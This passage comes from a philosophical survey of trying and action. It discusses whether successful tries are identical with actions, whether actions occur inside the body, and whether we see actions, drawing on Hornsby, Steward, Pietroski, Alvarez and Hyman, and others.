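| Add "not" | Wrong: "his not opening of the door" | Right: "his not trying to open the door" |
| Add an adjective | Right: "his violent opening of the door" | Wrong: "his violent trying to open the door" |
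| Add an adverb | Wrong: "his happily opening of the door" | Right: "his happily trying to open the door" |
| Make it plural | Right: "his openings of the door" | Wrong: "his tryings to open the door" |
| Put it in the past | Wrong: "his having opened of the door" | Right: "his having tried to open the door" |

In these phrases "opening" works like a noun for a kind of event we can describe and count, while "trying" still works like a verb. We should expect this if "try" only abbreviates a schema.

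The grammatical evidence against tryings is weaker than it looks. Without "of", "opening" behaves like "trying". We can say "his not opening the door" and "his having opened the door", and nobody concludes that there are no openings. "Trying" lacks a second use as an ordinary noun, but English may not need one because it has "attempt". We can say "his violent attempts to open the door" and "his three attempts". Ludwig could reply that a man who made three attempts did three things with the intention of opening the door. That is plausible, but then the case against tryings has to rest on the schema rather than on the grammar of "trying".

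### Wiggling one's ears

The schema seems to fail when a person tries but does nothing. Ludwig imagines trying to wiggle his ears after seeing someone else do it. They don't move at all, and he doesn't know which muscles to use or what it would feel like to succeed. It is therefore unclear what he did with the intention of wiggling them.

One answer is that the person performed an act of will. Ludwig rejects this because he finds no intentions in himself to perform acts of will, and people generally know what they intend. He also doubts that such acts would explain anything. If a person can perform an act of will without first performing another act, he sees no reason why she can't move her arm in the same way.

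Ludwig's own answer is that "do" covers more than actions. If someone asks what you were doing this afternoon, you can answer "sleeping" or "getting sunburned". So the verb that replaces ψ doesn't have to be a verb of action. When Ludwig tried to wiggle his ears, he intended to wiggle them there and then, and he began to carry out that intention. He takes this beginning to be a process rather than an action, one that takes place when a person has such an intention and recognises that now is the time. The process still has a purpose, because the intention is to make his ears wiggle. The same account applies to Mary, who began to carry out her intention to raise her hand.

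This gives "with the intention of" a broader sense than usual. Ludwig also has to narrow it in another respect, because someone who buys paint with the intention of painting her house isn't yet trying to paint it. He counts only steps that belong to the painting itself, such as getting the paint from the can to the wall. By this standard, neither buying a ticket to Kathmandu nor flying there is trying to climb Everest.

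But beginning to carry out an intention happens at a particular time and has causes and effects, so it looks much like the event O'Shaughnessy was arguing for. Ludwig can agree that it took place, but he denies that trying is always an event of this kind. When Mary tries to light up the hall, for example, she turns on the light with that intention. She also begins to carry out an intention to move her finger, but Ludwig doesn't count this as an attempt to light up the hall. Similarly, an assassin may intend to pull a trigger by moving his finger, and to destabilise an empire by killing an archduke, without intending to destabilise an empire by moving his finger. So even if O'Shaughnessy's argument shows that there was an event in Mary's case, it doesn't follow that the same sort of event occurs whenever anyone tries.

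It is harder to accept that Mary did nothing intentionally, as Ludwig explicitly says of trying to move a paralysed limb. If the surgeon said "try again" and Mary agreed and did so, she would seem to be complying with a request. If she refused, the surgeon could ask her why. Ludwig himself says that a person can intend to try to start a car, and then try intentionally. Hugh McCann, whose account of trying is otherwise close to Ludwig's, holds that the paralysed person intentionally wills the movement. To avoid that conclusion, Ludwig must explain how Mary can do what the surgeon asks, on purpose and twice, without performing any action.

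## When a try succeeds, is it the same event as the action?

Hornsby thinks that when Mary raises a healthy arm, her trying to raise it and her raising it are the same event. Her identity claim is that every action is an event of trying to do something, but she adds, in a line Ruben quotes from her 1980 book, that "even if all actions are tryings, not all tryings are actions." So Mary's try in the hospital, when her arm was paralysed, can be a try without being an action.

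On Hornsby's view, Mary's raising her arm is a try that worked, just as a winning lottery ticket is a ticket that won. Most tickets don't win, and the draw makes one a winner without changing anything on the paper.

An action can be the same event as a try at something else. The man who alerted a prowler by turning on the light wasn't trying to alert anyone, but his alerting the prowler was the same event as his trying to turn on the light. The identity claim therefore doesn't require the matching form of the ubiquity thesis, though it does require that events of trying exist, a view Payton defends in *Attempts* (2021) and Ruben rejects.

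### Nothing further to do

Suppose Mary wants a taxi. She raises her arm, and a driver sees it and stops. Hornsby's argument applies to this case roughly as follows.

1. Mary raised her arm on purpose, so she tried to raise it.
2. Once she had tried, there was nothing further for her to do. Her nerves and muscles did the rest.
3. A person's action is her own contribution to what happens, and doesn't include the effects of that contribution.
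4. So there was no action of raising her arm in addition to her trying to raise it.
5. But she did raise her arm. So that action was her trying, and we can call it "raising her arm" because it caused her arm to go up.

The argument follows Davidson's treatment of killing. If a gunman shoots someone on Monday and the victim dies on Thursday, the gunman had nothing left to do after Monday, so his action was over by then. Davidson said that we never do more than move our bodies, and the rest is up to nature. Candlish and Wilson point out that Hornsby extends this idea to what happens inside the body. Moving an arm also depends on nature, since the nerves and muscles have to work. In *Action and Trying*, McGinn accordingly revises Davidson's remark to the claim that we never do more than try to do things.

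If Hornsby is right, Mary performed one action outside the station, and more descriptions of it became true as its effects spread.

| Time | What happens | What we can now truly say |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00:00 | Mary tries | She tried to raise her arm, and tried to stop a taxi |
| A fraction of a second later | Her arm goes up | She raised her arm |
| 6:00:01 | The driver sees her arm | She signalled to the driver |
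| 6:00:05 | The taxi stops | She stopped a taxi |

"Stopping the taxi" may describe Mary's action by something that happened later. If so, she could have stopped the taxi before it stopped, though that may seem impossible. Similarly, if a woman buys a lottery ticket on Tuesday and it wins on Saturday, she bought the winning ticket on Tuesday, even though nobody could have called it that until Saturday.

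This doesn't remove all the awkwardness. Pietroski (1998), in *Actions, Adjuncts, and Agency*, notes that it sounds wrong to say that Booth killed Lincoln the day before Lincoln died, but fine to say that Booth shot him the day before he died. If "killing" only described an earlier event by its result, both sentences should sound fine.

Step 2 also needs some care, because Mary may have to keep her arm up while the taxi approaches and lift it again when it sags. She would then have more to do after she first tried at six o'clock. Hornsby can reply that Mary went on trying for as long as she held her arm up. Step 2 would then mean that Mary did nothing *besides* trying, which is more plausible than saying that her trying was over before her arm moved. But this makes raising an arm less like shooting somebody, where the gunman has finished before the victim dies.

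The argument depends mostly on step 3. After a baker puts a cake in the oven and closes the door, he may have nothing more to do for forty minutes. Yet if someone asks him during that time what he is doing, he can say that he is baking a cake. So having nothing more to do doesn't by itself show that a person's action is over. Hornsby has to say that the baker's action, strictly speaking, ended when he closed the door, and that the rest is its effect.

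One reason Steward gives for keeping effects out of actions is that including them would multiply actions far beyond what we need. If Mary's raising her arm included her arm's going up, then her stopping the taxi would presumably include the taxi's stopping. These would be two actions, because only the second would have the taxi's stopping as a part. Her signalling to the driver would be another, and every further effect would bring a further action.

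### What Booth did with his finger

Pietroski defends Hornsby's view using the grammar of action sentences. He starts with a problem for Davidson, who held both that Booth's pulling the trigger was his shooting Lincoln and that phrases like "with a pistol" describe events. Booth shot Lincoln with a pistol, but he pulled the trigger with his finger, not with a pistol. If the shooting and the pulling were one event, that event would have been both with a pistol and not with a pistol.

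One answer is that "with a pistol" works like "big". A big ant is a small animal, but it is still one creature. Davidson made a similar point about swimming the Channel in record time, which is quick for a swim but slow for a crossing. Pietroski finds this answer strained because "with a pistol" doesn't seem to compare the event with others of its kind.

Pietroski's own solution is that verbs like "shoot" and "pull" apply to larger events that have actions as parts. When a row of dominoes falls, the fall of the first domino is part of the whole event and causes the rest. Pietroski says the first fall *grounds* the larger event. He thinks the shooting, the pulling and the killing were three larger events, all grounded by one action of Booth's. The pulling ended when the trigger had gone back, the shooting when the bullet entered Lincoln, and the killing when Lincoln died. Only the shooting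 and the killing were done with a pistol.

"Booth's shooting of Lincoln" can therefore refer either to the larger event or to the action that grounds it. This explains why it sounds wrong to say that Booth killed Lincoln before Lincoln died, since the larger event wasn't over until the death. It also preserves Davidson's view that Booth's *action* of killing Lincoln was his action of pulling the trigger. Pietroski observes that Lincoln would still have died if Booth had dropped dead as soon as he fired.

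Pietroski then asks what kind of event this action was. We can't learn this from verbs like "melt", which describe an action by its result. If Nora melted some chocolate, then something she did caused it to melt. But "Nora tried to lift the rock" describes an event by what she was aiming at, and doesn't entail that the rock went up. We are therefore free to say that this event is the action itself. If she succeeds, we have no reason to add a further action that starts the lifting. Nora, he writes, "did not do two separate things".

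But grammar alone doesn't establish this conclusion. Pietroski accepts that the grammar allows Nora's action of moving her finger to be the finger's moving, since in his technical sense every event grounds itself. He rejects that identification because of unusual cases. If Nora pushes her finger with a pencil, or raises her left arm with a pulley, the movement of her finger or arm is clearly an effect of her action. He thinks we should say the same when she moves her finger in the ordinary way, unless there is a good reason not to.

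A critic may think there is a good reason, since Nora ordinarily moves her finger without first doing anything else to it. Pietroski replies mainly by appealing to his conception of action. He thinks that our actions are, practically by definition, our own contributions to what happens, as opposed to the results. Step 3 of Hornsby's argument uses the same conception, so someone who doubts that step will doubt this too.

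His solution also narrows the dispute. "Mary's raising of her arm" can refer to her try or to a larger event that begins with her try and ends with her arm in the air. If it refers to the larger event, O'Shaughnessy was right in 1973 to call the trying a part of it. The remaining disagreement is about which of these events should be called the "action".

### How far does a try extend?

O'Shaughnessy changed his view in *The Will* (1980). According to Candlish and Wilson, he now held that Mary's trying to raise her arm, her raising it and her arm's going up are bound together in a single event, which starts in her brain and isn't complete until her arm has moved. So he agreed with Hornsby that the successful try is the action, but he thought the arm's going up was part of the action, while she thought it was an effect of the action.

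Candlish and Wilson accuse him of contradicting himself. He says that a striving in the brain precedes and causes the arm's going up. But he also says that "strive" and "try" name the whole event, including the arm's going up, and that an event can't cause something it includes.

When a kitchen fire spreads to the roof, the burning of the kitchen causes the burning of the roof, and both are parts of one fire. Similarly, O'Shaughnessy could say that the early part of Mary's try caused her arm to go up, and that her arm's going up was the last part of the same try. He would only have to stop using "try" for both the early part and the whole. Candlish and Wilson themselves doubt his assumption that an event can't cause something it includes.

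They also think O'Shaughnessy treats events inside and outside the body differently without giving a good reason. He agrees with Davidson that a killing doesn't include the death, but he says that raising an arm does include the arm's going up. Still, they think he does justice to the natural idea that the movements of our bodies are parts of what we do.

Frederick Adams and Alfred Mele avoid this imbalance. As Ludwig summarises their view, trying is a process that sometimes reaches the movements of the body, and perhaps things beyond it, and sometimes stops short. They too accept that a successful try is identical with the action it aims at, but they think this event extends further the more the try achieves. If Mary's try to stop a taxi reaches as far as the taxi, it lasts until six o'clock and five seconds, while her try to raise her arm ended when her arm was up. She would then have made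 at least two tries, where Hornsby counts one.

Richard Taylor, George Wilson and Cleveland instead identify trying with physical action. They hold that a person tries to do one thing by doing another, more basic thing, and that her trying is this more basic action. For example, when Mary raised her arm to stop a taxi, her trying to stop it was her raising her arm. Ruben adds that they presumably have to say that trying to perform a basic action is just performing it, since no more basic physical action is available. Cleveland's dissertation, *Acting, Willing and Trying* (1986), identifies both physical actions and physical tryings with movements that the agent performs.

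Cleveland's view conflicts with Hornsby's theory, but it is compatible with the claim that a successful try is the action. If Mary's trying to stop the taxi was her raising her arm, and her raising her arm was her stopping the taxi, then her trying to stop it was her stopping it. Hornsby and Cleveland disagree about what sort of event this was. Hornsby infers from "her action was her try" that the action is the kind of event that can occur when nothing moves. Cleveland can instead conclude that her try, when it succeeds, is an ordinary movement of her arm that anyone can see.

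If the try and the action are the same event, that alone doesn't make either description more fundamental. Cleveland, in *Act descriptions basic actions trying*, asks why "trying" should reveal an action's nature better than its other descriptions do. O'Shaughnessy's answer was that "trying to raise an arm" is the essential description of the event, but this doesn't follow from Davidson's view that we can describe one action in many ways.

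McGinn rejects the assumption that there is only one event to describe. He thinks raising an arm consists of two actions, the person's act of trying and her brain's act of setting the right muscles going. A footballer thinks about the goal and not about her leg, so something else has to control the details of the kick, but it doesn't follow that she performs two actions. Her brain's activity may be necessary for her kick without being something she does, as Ruben said about Mary's heartbeat.

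### Stopping a flood

Ruben uses an example to argue that a try can't be identical with the physical actions by which someone tries. To stop a flood, a man has to start a pump, lower a barrier and close a sluice, and unless he does all three, the flood won't slow at all. He does them one after another. Ruben says that the man tried once to stop the flood but performed three actions. If his try were identical with each of them, they would be identical with one another, which they aren't. And there is no reason to pick one of the three as the try.

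An obvious reply is that the try had three stages, each of which was one of the actions. Ruben then changes the example so that the man lowers the barrier with one hand while he closes the sluice with the other. A single stage would now have to be both actions. Ruben also objects to saying that this stage is the two actions taken together.

His objections concern a standard theory of parts and wholes, on which any things at all have a sum, and a sum couldn't have had different parts. If the man also winks at someone while lowering the barrier, there is a sum of the wink and the lowering, but that sum isn't a stage of his try. Ruben also thinks an attempt could have had different parts. Two people can disagree about whether Edmund Hillary forged a route through the Khumbu Icefall on his way up Everest and still be talking about the same attempt. If the attempt were a sum, they would be talking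 about different attempts.

These are good reasons not to treat tries as sums, but a try could have parts without being a sum. Ruben himself says that the Great War could have had one battle fewer and still been the same war. If battles can be parts of a war in some more ordinary way, the man's actions could be parts of his try in that way too. "Lowering the barrier was part of his attempt to stop the flood" sounds normal, though Ruben doubts that anyone ordinarily thinks of trying this way. The wink wasn't part of the attempt because he didn't wink in order to stop the flood.

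Ruben argues against the view of Taylor, Wilson and Cleveland, and he classes Hornsby separately. But the example also bears on how she counts actions. In *Action and aberration*, Hornsby holds that someone who does one thing by doing another performs only one action. If the man stopped the flood by starting the pump, by lowering the barrier and by closing the sluice, this principle seems to make his stopping the flood identical to three different actions.

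She can answer that none of these things stopped the flood on its own. He stopped it by doing all three, so his stopping the flood was one larger action with three parts. His trying to stop it had the same three parts. The example therefore gives no reason to think that the trying and the stopping were two events.

It does show that an action needn't be a single event at the start of a chain of effects. That picture fits Pietroski's example of a pool player who sinks two balls with one shot, where one action has two results, but not the man at the flood, who had already begun trying when he started the pump but still had two things to do. Pietroski's idea of grounding has the same difficulty, because no single action of the man's caused everything else that went into stopping the flood. Pietroski allows that a weaker relation than grounding might cover more cases.

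### Could the same event have failed?

A different objection is that a successful try could have failed, while a successful action couldn't have.

1. Mary's trying to raise her arm could have occurred without her arm's going up, for instance if someone had grabbed her sleeve.
2. Her raising her arm couldn't have occurred without her arm's going up.
3. If her trying and her raising were one event, whatever was possible for one would be possible for the other.
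4. So they were two events.

The reply is that step 2 is ambiguous. It could mean that nothing counts as Mary's raising her arm unless her arm goes up, which is true. It could also mean that the event that was her raising her arm couldn't have occurred unless her arm went up, which doesn't follow. Similarly, a winning lottery ticket can't be a losing one, but the same ticket could have lost if the draw had gone differently. If someone had grabbed Mary's sleeve, the same event might have occurred, and only the description "raising her arm" would have been false of it.

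A successful try is very plausibly the same event as the action when the action has distant effects. The event that was Mary's stopping the taxi could have occurred even if the taxi hadn't stopped, in the sense that the driver might have ignored what she did. The identity is less obvious for raising an arm, because philosophers disagree about whether the arm's going up is part of the event.

Pietroski argues that a successful try is not the same event as the action. In his example, Nora tries to clench her fist while someone holds her hand open. Her muscles contract, but her fist doesn't close. He thinks her contribution is the same as when she succeeds, so her action should be the same kind of event in both cases. Ruben makes a related objection to the physical action theory. If a successful try to lower a barrier is a lowering and an unsuccessful one is something else, there are two kinds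 of trying where there seemed to be one.

This argument is weaker than it looks. A runner may run the first hundred metres of a two-hundred-metre race exactly as she would run a hundred-metre race, but the longer run isn't the same kind of event as its first half. If Nora's clenching her fist includes the fist's closing, it may likewise begin the same way as her failed try and still be a different kind of event.

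But a philosopher who includes the movement in the action can also resist the objection. On Adams and Mele's view, Mary's try is a process that could have stopped sooner, just as a two-hour concert could have ended after one hour if the lights had failed and still have been the same concert. So the objection doesn't show that the successful try and the action are different events, on either view of how far a try extends. It succeeds only if the movement is *essential* to the action, and our calling the action "raising her arm" doesn't show that it is.

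O'Shaughnessy has another argument of this kind. Mary's trying to raise her arm causes her arm to go up. If her trying is her raising it, then her raising her arm also causes her arm to go up, which he thinks is absurd. Candlish and Wilson reply that it sounds absurd only because of how we describe the cause. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true but uninformative. Similarly, "her raising her arm caused her arm to go up" may be true but explain nothing, because the description of the cause already mentions the effect.

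### Trying to try

Holguín and Lederman reach a similar conclusion by another route, which depends on their view that to try to try to do something *just is* to try to do it. Ludwig, like Hunter, denies that a person can try to try. On Ludwig's account, someone who was trying to try to open a door would be doing something with the intention of doing something with the intention of opening it. This is certainly odd, but perhaps only because the extra words add nothing, as Holguín and Lederman think.

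Holguín and Lederman point out that if someone advises you to try to try something impossible because it is liberating, you can follow the advice by trying something impossible. Conversely, suppose someone asks whether you tried to lift a rock with your mind, and you answer, "No, but I tried to try." It is hard to see what you could mean. You can't mean that you scrunched up your face in the wrong way, since there is no right way. An exhausted student may say "I tried to try, but I couldn't", but she probably means that she couldn't make much of an effort. Holguín and Lederman use "try" in a sense that doesn't require much effort.

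They compare trying with beginning. Asking when you began to begin to quit drinking seems to be just a strange way of asking when you began to quit.

The philosopher Adam Elga suggested a counterexample to them. A yoga teacher tells her students to breathe from the diaphragm naturally, without trying to. One student can't manage this and ends up trying to breathe that way. He seems to have tried to do so without trying to try, since he wanted to avoid trying.

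Holguín and Lederman agree that the yoga student was trying not to try, but deny that this rules out trying to try. A darts player may have learned that she hits the bullseye only when she aims a foot above it. When she needs a bullseye, she tries to hit it by trying not to hit it. They suspect that the yoga example seems convincing because we think of *conscious* trying. The student may not have consciously tried to try, but people try to do many things without thinking about them, such as spelling words correctly. This answer is possible, but the student had no plan that involved trying, whereas the darts player's plan involves trying to hit the bullseye.

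Their argument about basic action can be set out as follows, leaving aside side effects that a person foresees but doesn't want.

1. Whatever a person does intentionally, she does by trying to do it.
2. If she does something as a basic action, she does it intentionally and not by doing anything else.
3. So if she does something as a basic action, she does it by trying to do it, and trying to do it isn't anything else.
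4. So for her to do that thing just is for her to try to do it.

So all basic actions are tryings. This seems to lead to a regress. Trying is something people do intentionally, so by step 1 Mary tries to raise her arm by trying to try to raise it, and does that by trying to try to try. If these tryings were all different, she could never do anything as a basic action. But if trying to try is just trying, they are all the same, and there is no regress.

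Since Mary can try to raise her arm and fail, raising it and trying to raise it can't be the same thing to do. The argument therefore seems to imply that raising an arm is never basic, and that the basic thing Mary does is try to raise it. But Hornsby says in *Action and aberration* that raising one's arm usually is basic. So a great deal depends on step 1.

Holguín and Lederman support step 1 by noting that people can often say "if I hadn't tried to move that way, I wouldn't have moved that way". They also think that if you asked a room of people how many had moved their fingers intentionally, and then how many had moved them by trying to, you wouldn't expect a smaller number the second time. The first point shows at most that the movement depends on the trying, which would also be true if the trying were only part of the action. The second is better evidence, though people might count themselves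 both times without distinguishing "by trying to" from "on purpose".

If step 1 is true, there is a shorter argument for the identity claim than the one about having nothing further to do. Mary raised her arm by trying to raise it. By Hornsby's principle, she performed only one action, so her raising her arm was her trying to raise it.

Holguín and Lederman don't draw this conclusion about events. Their argument concerns the things people do, and they stay neutral on whether there are particular events of trying at all. Ruben could therefore agree that all basic actions are tryings, in their sense, and still deny that Mary's raising her arm was identical with any event of trying.

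## If actions are tries, do they take place inside the body?

If Mary's raising her arm is the same event as her trying to raise it, it must happen wherever her trying happens. In 1980 Hornsby placed this event inside Mary, probably in her brain. Hornsby thought that if we traced the causes of the arm's going up back through the muscles and nerves, we would eventually stop finding events that Mary made happen, because we would have reached her action. On this view, when Mary hails a taxi, her action is over before her arm has moved.

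Few philosophers have been able to believe that actions take place inside the body, but the arguments for this view are hard to fault. Steward finds three of them in Hornsby's book, and they rely on claims that many of Hornsby's critics accept.

### Verbs, muscles and tries

One argument starts from transitive verbs like "melt" and "raise". For example, Jane melted the chocolate only if she caused it to melt. Hornsby traced this claim to a book that John Wilkins published in 1668, and knew of nobody who had questioned it. For Mary, the argument goes like this.

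1. Mary raised her arm, so she caused her arm to go up.
2. So her raising her arm was an event that caused her arm to go up.
3. The events that cause an arm to go up occur inside the body.
4. So her raising her arm occurred inside her body.

Step 1 is about what a person caused, and step 2 is about what an event caused. Hornsby connected them with the example of Rupert waking Rachel, in which something Rupert did caused Rachel's waking up. This is natural enough, but as Candlish and Wilson point out, Rupert and Rachel are separate, and so are Jane and the chocolate. Mary isn't separate from her arm in this way. Perhaps "her arm went up" is only a less informative description of her raising it, as "heavy object" is a less informative description of a rhinoceros.

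Candlish and Wilson suspect that the argument works only if Mary and her body are two things, which would bring Hornsby close to Descartes. Hornsby (1998), in *Dualism in action*, answers that her account is compatible with thoroughly rejecting dualism, and that such criticisms count instead against some physicalist theories. She doesn't have to be a dualist, since one part of a person can affect another. But once we say this, we no longer have a reason to identify Mary's action with the part that affects the other.

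Hornsby's argument from muscles begins with an experimenter who asks Mary to contract certain muscles in her forearm. Mary knows she can do this by clenching her fist, so she does. Her clenching her fist seems to have caused the muscles to contract, but they contracted before her fist closed. If the clenching caused the contraction, the clenching must have happened even earlier, and where physiologists look for the causes of muscle contractions. The experimenter isn't essential, because the same muscles contract whenever anyone clenches a fist.

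Hornsby was later inclined to deny that anyone contracts her muscles by clenching her fist. Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, explain how we might deny this in the similar case of someone who raises his arm because he wants certain events to occur in his brain. By raising it he makes sure that those events *have* occurred, but he doesn't cause them. People often make sure of things without causing them, as when someone looks in the letterbox to make sure the post has come. Alvarez and Hyman are less certain about muscle contractions, which they think lie near a vague boundary between what a person does and what the parts of her body do.

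The remaining argument is about trying. People try whenever they act intentionally, but sometimes they try without moving, as Mary did in the hospital. A try like that doesn't reach the surface of the body. If the same is true of successful tries, and actions are successful tries, then actions don't reach the surface either.

The weak point is the step from failed tries to successful ones. According to Candlish and Wilson, Hornsby takes this step because success depends on luck. The same try could have occurred whether or not the arm went up, so the arm's going up can't be part of it. They reply that the Ardennes offensive was part of the Second World War, although the war would still have occurred without it. This is a good reply, but it shows only that a successful try *could* include the arm's movement.

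### Extending the try to the skin

O'Shaughnessy thought that an action includes the bodily movement. He argued that if actions were wholly internal, chopping and running would take place in the brain, touching a thing wouldn't put anyone in direct contact with it, and nobody could directly see anyone act.

Candlish and Wilson find O'Shaughnessy's conclusion attractive but not his arguments. If Mary is in the kitchen, what happens in her brain also happens in the kitchen, so an action in her brain isn't hidden somewhere else. O'Shaughnessy also accepts a similar view about effects outside the body. If a boy breaks a window with a stone, O'Shaughnessy should probably say that the boy's action took place where he threw the stone. If breaking a window can happen where there is no window, it is unclear why running can't happen where there are no legs.

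It is also hard to see why an action should end exactly at the skin. McGinn asks whether a person who lifts her arm moves the bone in it but not the sleeve on it, and what we should say if the arm is partly artificial. He thinks the body has no special place in the theory of action.

Candlish and Wilson also suggest how O'Shaughnessy could resolve the contradiction they found in his theory, that trying both causes the arm's going up and includes it. An early part of an action can cause a later part, just as a fire in the kitchen can spread to the roof. The philosopher David Lewis called this piecemeal causation.

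This also answers an objection of Hornsby's. She thought that if clenching a fist caused the muscles to contract, and the contraction caused the fist to close, then the closing couldn't be part of the clenching, because that would create a causal loop. There is no loop if an early part of the clenching causes the contraction and the closing is a later part.

Candlish and Wilson also say that the early part of the action is the trying, yet is identical with the whole action because it grows into it, as a plant grows. The comparison is doubtful because, although a seedling is the same plant as the tree it becomes, the first minute of a concert isn't the same event as the whole concert. It would be better to say that Mary's trying lasted until her arm was up, and that the early part was only its first stage.

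### Causes and causings

Steward wants to keep the identity claim without making the arm's going up part of the action, because she thinks including it would give Mary a new action for every effect. She therefore distinguishes the causes of an event from the causing of it.

When a washing machine spins clothes, switches click and circuits close inside it. These events are among the causes of the clothes' spinning. But none of them is the machine's spinning the clothes, because the whole machine spins them, not a switch. Anyone can watch the machine spin the clothes, while the events inside it are out of sight. So the machine's *causing* the clothes to spin is not one of the internal *causes* of their spinning.

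Steward says the same about people. The firing of Mary's neurones was a cause of her arm's going up. Her raising her arm was her causing it to go up, and this happened where Mary was, outside the station. Step 2 of the argument from verbs is therefore wrong. Mary caused her arm to go up, so her action was a causing, but it doesn't follow that her action was a cause.

The distinction also helps with muscle contractions. A cause has to come before its effect, but Steward thinks a causing can continue after it. A golfer's hitting the ball is a single controlled sweep that continues after the club meets the ball, and golfers sometimes concentrate on the follow-through to get the shot right. Similarly, Mary's contracting her muscles was her clenching her fist, and it wasn't over until her fist had closed. A successful try is a causing, so it needn't be inside her body. A failed try isn't a causing,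 but Steward thinks it also happens where the person is, and that we needn't be able to locate it more exactly.

Steward supports this last claim with an argument that Hornsby herself published in 1993. Suppose Peter switches on a kettle. Neurones fire, muscles contract, his finger moves, the switch goes down and the element heats up. More research on Peter's nerves wouldn't tell us which of these events make up his action. Hornsby concluded that nobody could pick out an action while ignoring people and their reasons. But a physiologist can pick out the things that happen inside a body, such as digestion and the firing of neurones, without thinking about anyone's reasons. Steward argues that if she could never find an action there, we have little reason to say that one takes place there.

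Steward argues that when we look inside the body we are no longer looking at the person, and it is the person who acts. Her argument does not rest on vagueness about what an action includes, since we can be sure that a wedding took place inside a church even if it may be unclear which parts of the ceremony belong to the wedding.

The washing machine is a convincing example of something we can watch without seeing its inner workings. It is less clear that it shows there is a further event. Steward's causing isn't the clicking of the switches, the spinning of the clothes, or the two together, and it is hard to say what else was going on. The timing is also puzzling, because she holds that a killing can be over before the victim dies but that clenching a fist isn't over until the fist is clenched, and she offers no general rule. The difference may be that Mary is still controlling her fist as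 it closes, while a gunman has no control over the bullet after firing. But that would support the view that actions last as long as the agent's control does, which isn't quite the same as the view that they are causings.

### Are actions events at all?

Alvarez and Hyman agree with Steward that actions are causings, but they deny that causings are events. If Mary's raising her arm were an event, they argue, it would be either her arm's going up or a cause of it. It can't be her arm's going up, because causing something is different from the thing caused, just as making a pot is different from the pot. It can't be a cause of her arm's going up either, because such a cause would be hidden in her nervous system or have no location at all, and we can see people raise their arms without special apparatus.

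Steward would deny that these are the only two possibilities, since the causings she describes are events of neither kind. Alvarez and Hyman consider it uncontroversial that there are only two, though they acknowledge in a note that some philosophers treat an action as a larger event that includes the movement.

In their own view, to act is to exercise a power to make something happen. Acids have powers of this sort too. When an acid corrodes metal, chemists can describe the smaller events by which it does so, and it is still true that the acid corroded the metal. In the same way, the events in Mary's nerves explain how she is able to raise her arm.

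On this account, we can often say only roughly where an action took place. If a queen poisons a king in Elsinore on Tuesday and he dies in Hørsholm on Thursday, she killed him in Denmark that week. That is a sensible answer, and nobody would add that the killing happened in her head. But the account doesn't save Hornsby's claim that Mary's try and her action were one event, because if Alvarez and Hyman are right, her action wasn't an event at all.

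### Hornsby's retraction

In 1997 Hornsby withdrew the claim that actions occur inside the body, hoping to keep almost everything else in her theory. She still held that a person's moving her body causes her body to move. Adrian Haddock doubts that she can take back the talk of actions inside the body. The difficulty is that she still accepted step 2 of the argument about verbs, which leads to the unwanted conclusion unless she rejects step 3. She would have to say that Mary's action caused her arm to go up but wasn't among the causes inside her. Alvarez and Hyman object that the arm's going up would then have two sorts of causes, some in the nervous system and some not, and that it is hard to explain how they are related.

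Haddock thinks Hornsby should have given up step 2 and said that Mary's raising her arm *was* her arm's going up. He believes she resisted this because it seemed to commit her to the standard story of action, on which an action is a bodily movement caused by the agent's beliefs and desires. In *Agency and Actions*, Hornsby (2004) complains that this story leaves the agent out, and she still refuses to equate someone's moving her leg with her leg's movement.

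Haddock avoids the standard story by drawing on a theory of perception called disjunctivism. In *Introduction*, Haddock and Macpherson illustrate one version with a man to whom it looks as if there is a pig in front of him. Either he sees a pig, or it only seems to him that he does. Disjunctivists of this kind deny that he has the same inner experience in both cases, with a pig causing it in the first. They hold that seeing the pig is a different sort of state, and that we can't say what it is without mentioning the pig.

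Haddock treats movement in a similar way. "Mary's arm went up" may be true because she raised it or because it merely went up, as it would in a gust of wind. When she raises it, her arm's going up is her action, and it happens where her arm is. There isn't a mere movement that something inside her has turned into an action.

The obvious objection is that "raise" means something like "cause to go up", and nothing causes itself. By 2012 Hornsby had a reply. She suggested that raising an arm is an activity that Mary engages in for as long as her arm is going up, and that throughout this time she is causing her arm's going up. On this view, the causing is internal to the activity, so there aren't two events, one of which causes the other. O'Connell (2018), in *The Efficacy of the Good*, likewise places an agent's causal power within a single event, the action. Hornsby also allowed that events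 of fundamentally different sorts can fit the description "her arm's going up", which is very close to Haddock's proposal. So arguably she didn't give up the premise that had led her to place actions inside the body until 2012.

This raises a problem for the identity claim. Hornsby said in 2012 that a person is engaged in raising her arm from the moment it starts to rise. But when Mary tried to raise her arm in the hospital, it never started to rise. If her successful tries begin in the same way as that one, they begin slightly before her arm moves, and so before she is raising it. The try and the action would then not be the same event.

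Hornsby could answer that a successful try is a different sort of event from a failed one and begins only when the arm starts to move. This disjunctive account of trying would preserve the claim that actions are tries, but we could no longer compare a try to a lottery ticket, which is the same piece of paper whether it wins or loses.

### What the taxi driver sees

If actions occur inside the body, the driver who stops for Mary sees only an effect of her action, her arm going up. If Steward, Haddock, or Alvarez and Hyman are right, he sees the action itself, because he sees her raise her arm.

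In 1980 Hornsby was inclined to agree that we see actions. She suggested that, even though actions are internal, we might see one by seeing the place where it occurs, the person at the time, or its effects. Alvarez and Hyman reject all three suggestions. Looking at Hyde Park isn't a way of seeing an event in the nervous system of somebody standing there. We don't see a door open inside a house by looking at the house from the street, and we don't see a piston move by watching a car speed up.

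Hornsby later suggested that nothing important depends on whether actions are among the events we can see, and that people may have no firm opinion about it until they adopt a theory. She accepted that we see people doing things. For Alvarez and Hyman, this settles the question, because anyone who sees a soldier salute has seen a salute, and a salute is an action.

Steward reaches the same conclusion more cautiously. If I saw a ball rolling down a hill, then I saw a rolling of the ball, though nobody talks that way. So if the driver saw Mary raise her arm, he presumably saw her raising of it. Steward admits that this isn't conclusive, and there is some reason to doubt it. I can see the wind blow a man's hat off, although all I see is the hat leaving his head. Similarly, perhaps the driver sees Mary raise her arm only in the sense that he sees it go up and can tell that she is responsible.

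But this defence of Hornsby has an odd result. If Mary's action were an event in her brain, a surgeon looking at her exposed brain would have a better view of her hailing a taxi than the driver did. We would much more naturally say that the surgeon would see part of what made it possible for her to hail one.

Failed tries are harder to see. Steward suggests that someone watching Landry's patient might have seen him try to raise his arm without knowing that this was what they saw. She compares this to walking past a man who is pretending to be dead. I may take him for a corpse, but when I learn the truth I can say that I saw him pretending. The comparison doesn't work so well for Mary in the hospital. The man is lying still because he is pretending, so when I see him lying still I see something he is doing. Mary's arm would have lain still under the cloth whether or not she tried to raise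 it.

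## Does trying to do something require wanting, intending or expecting to do it?

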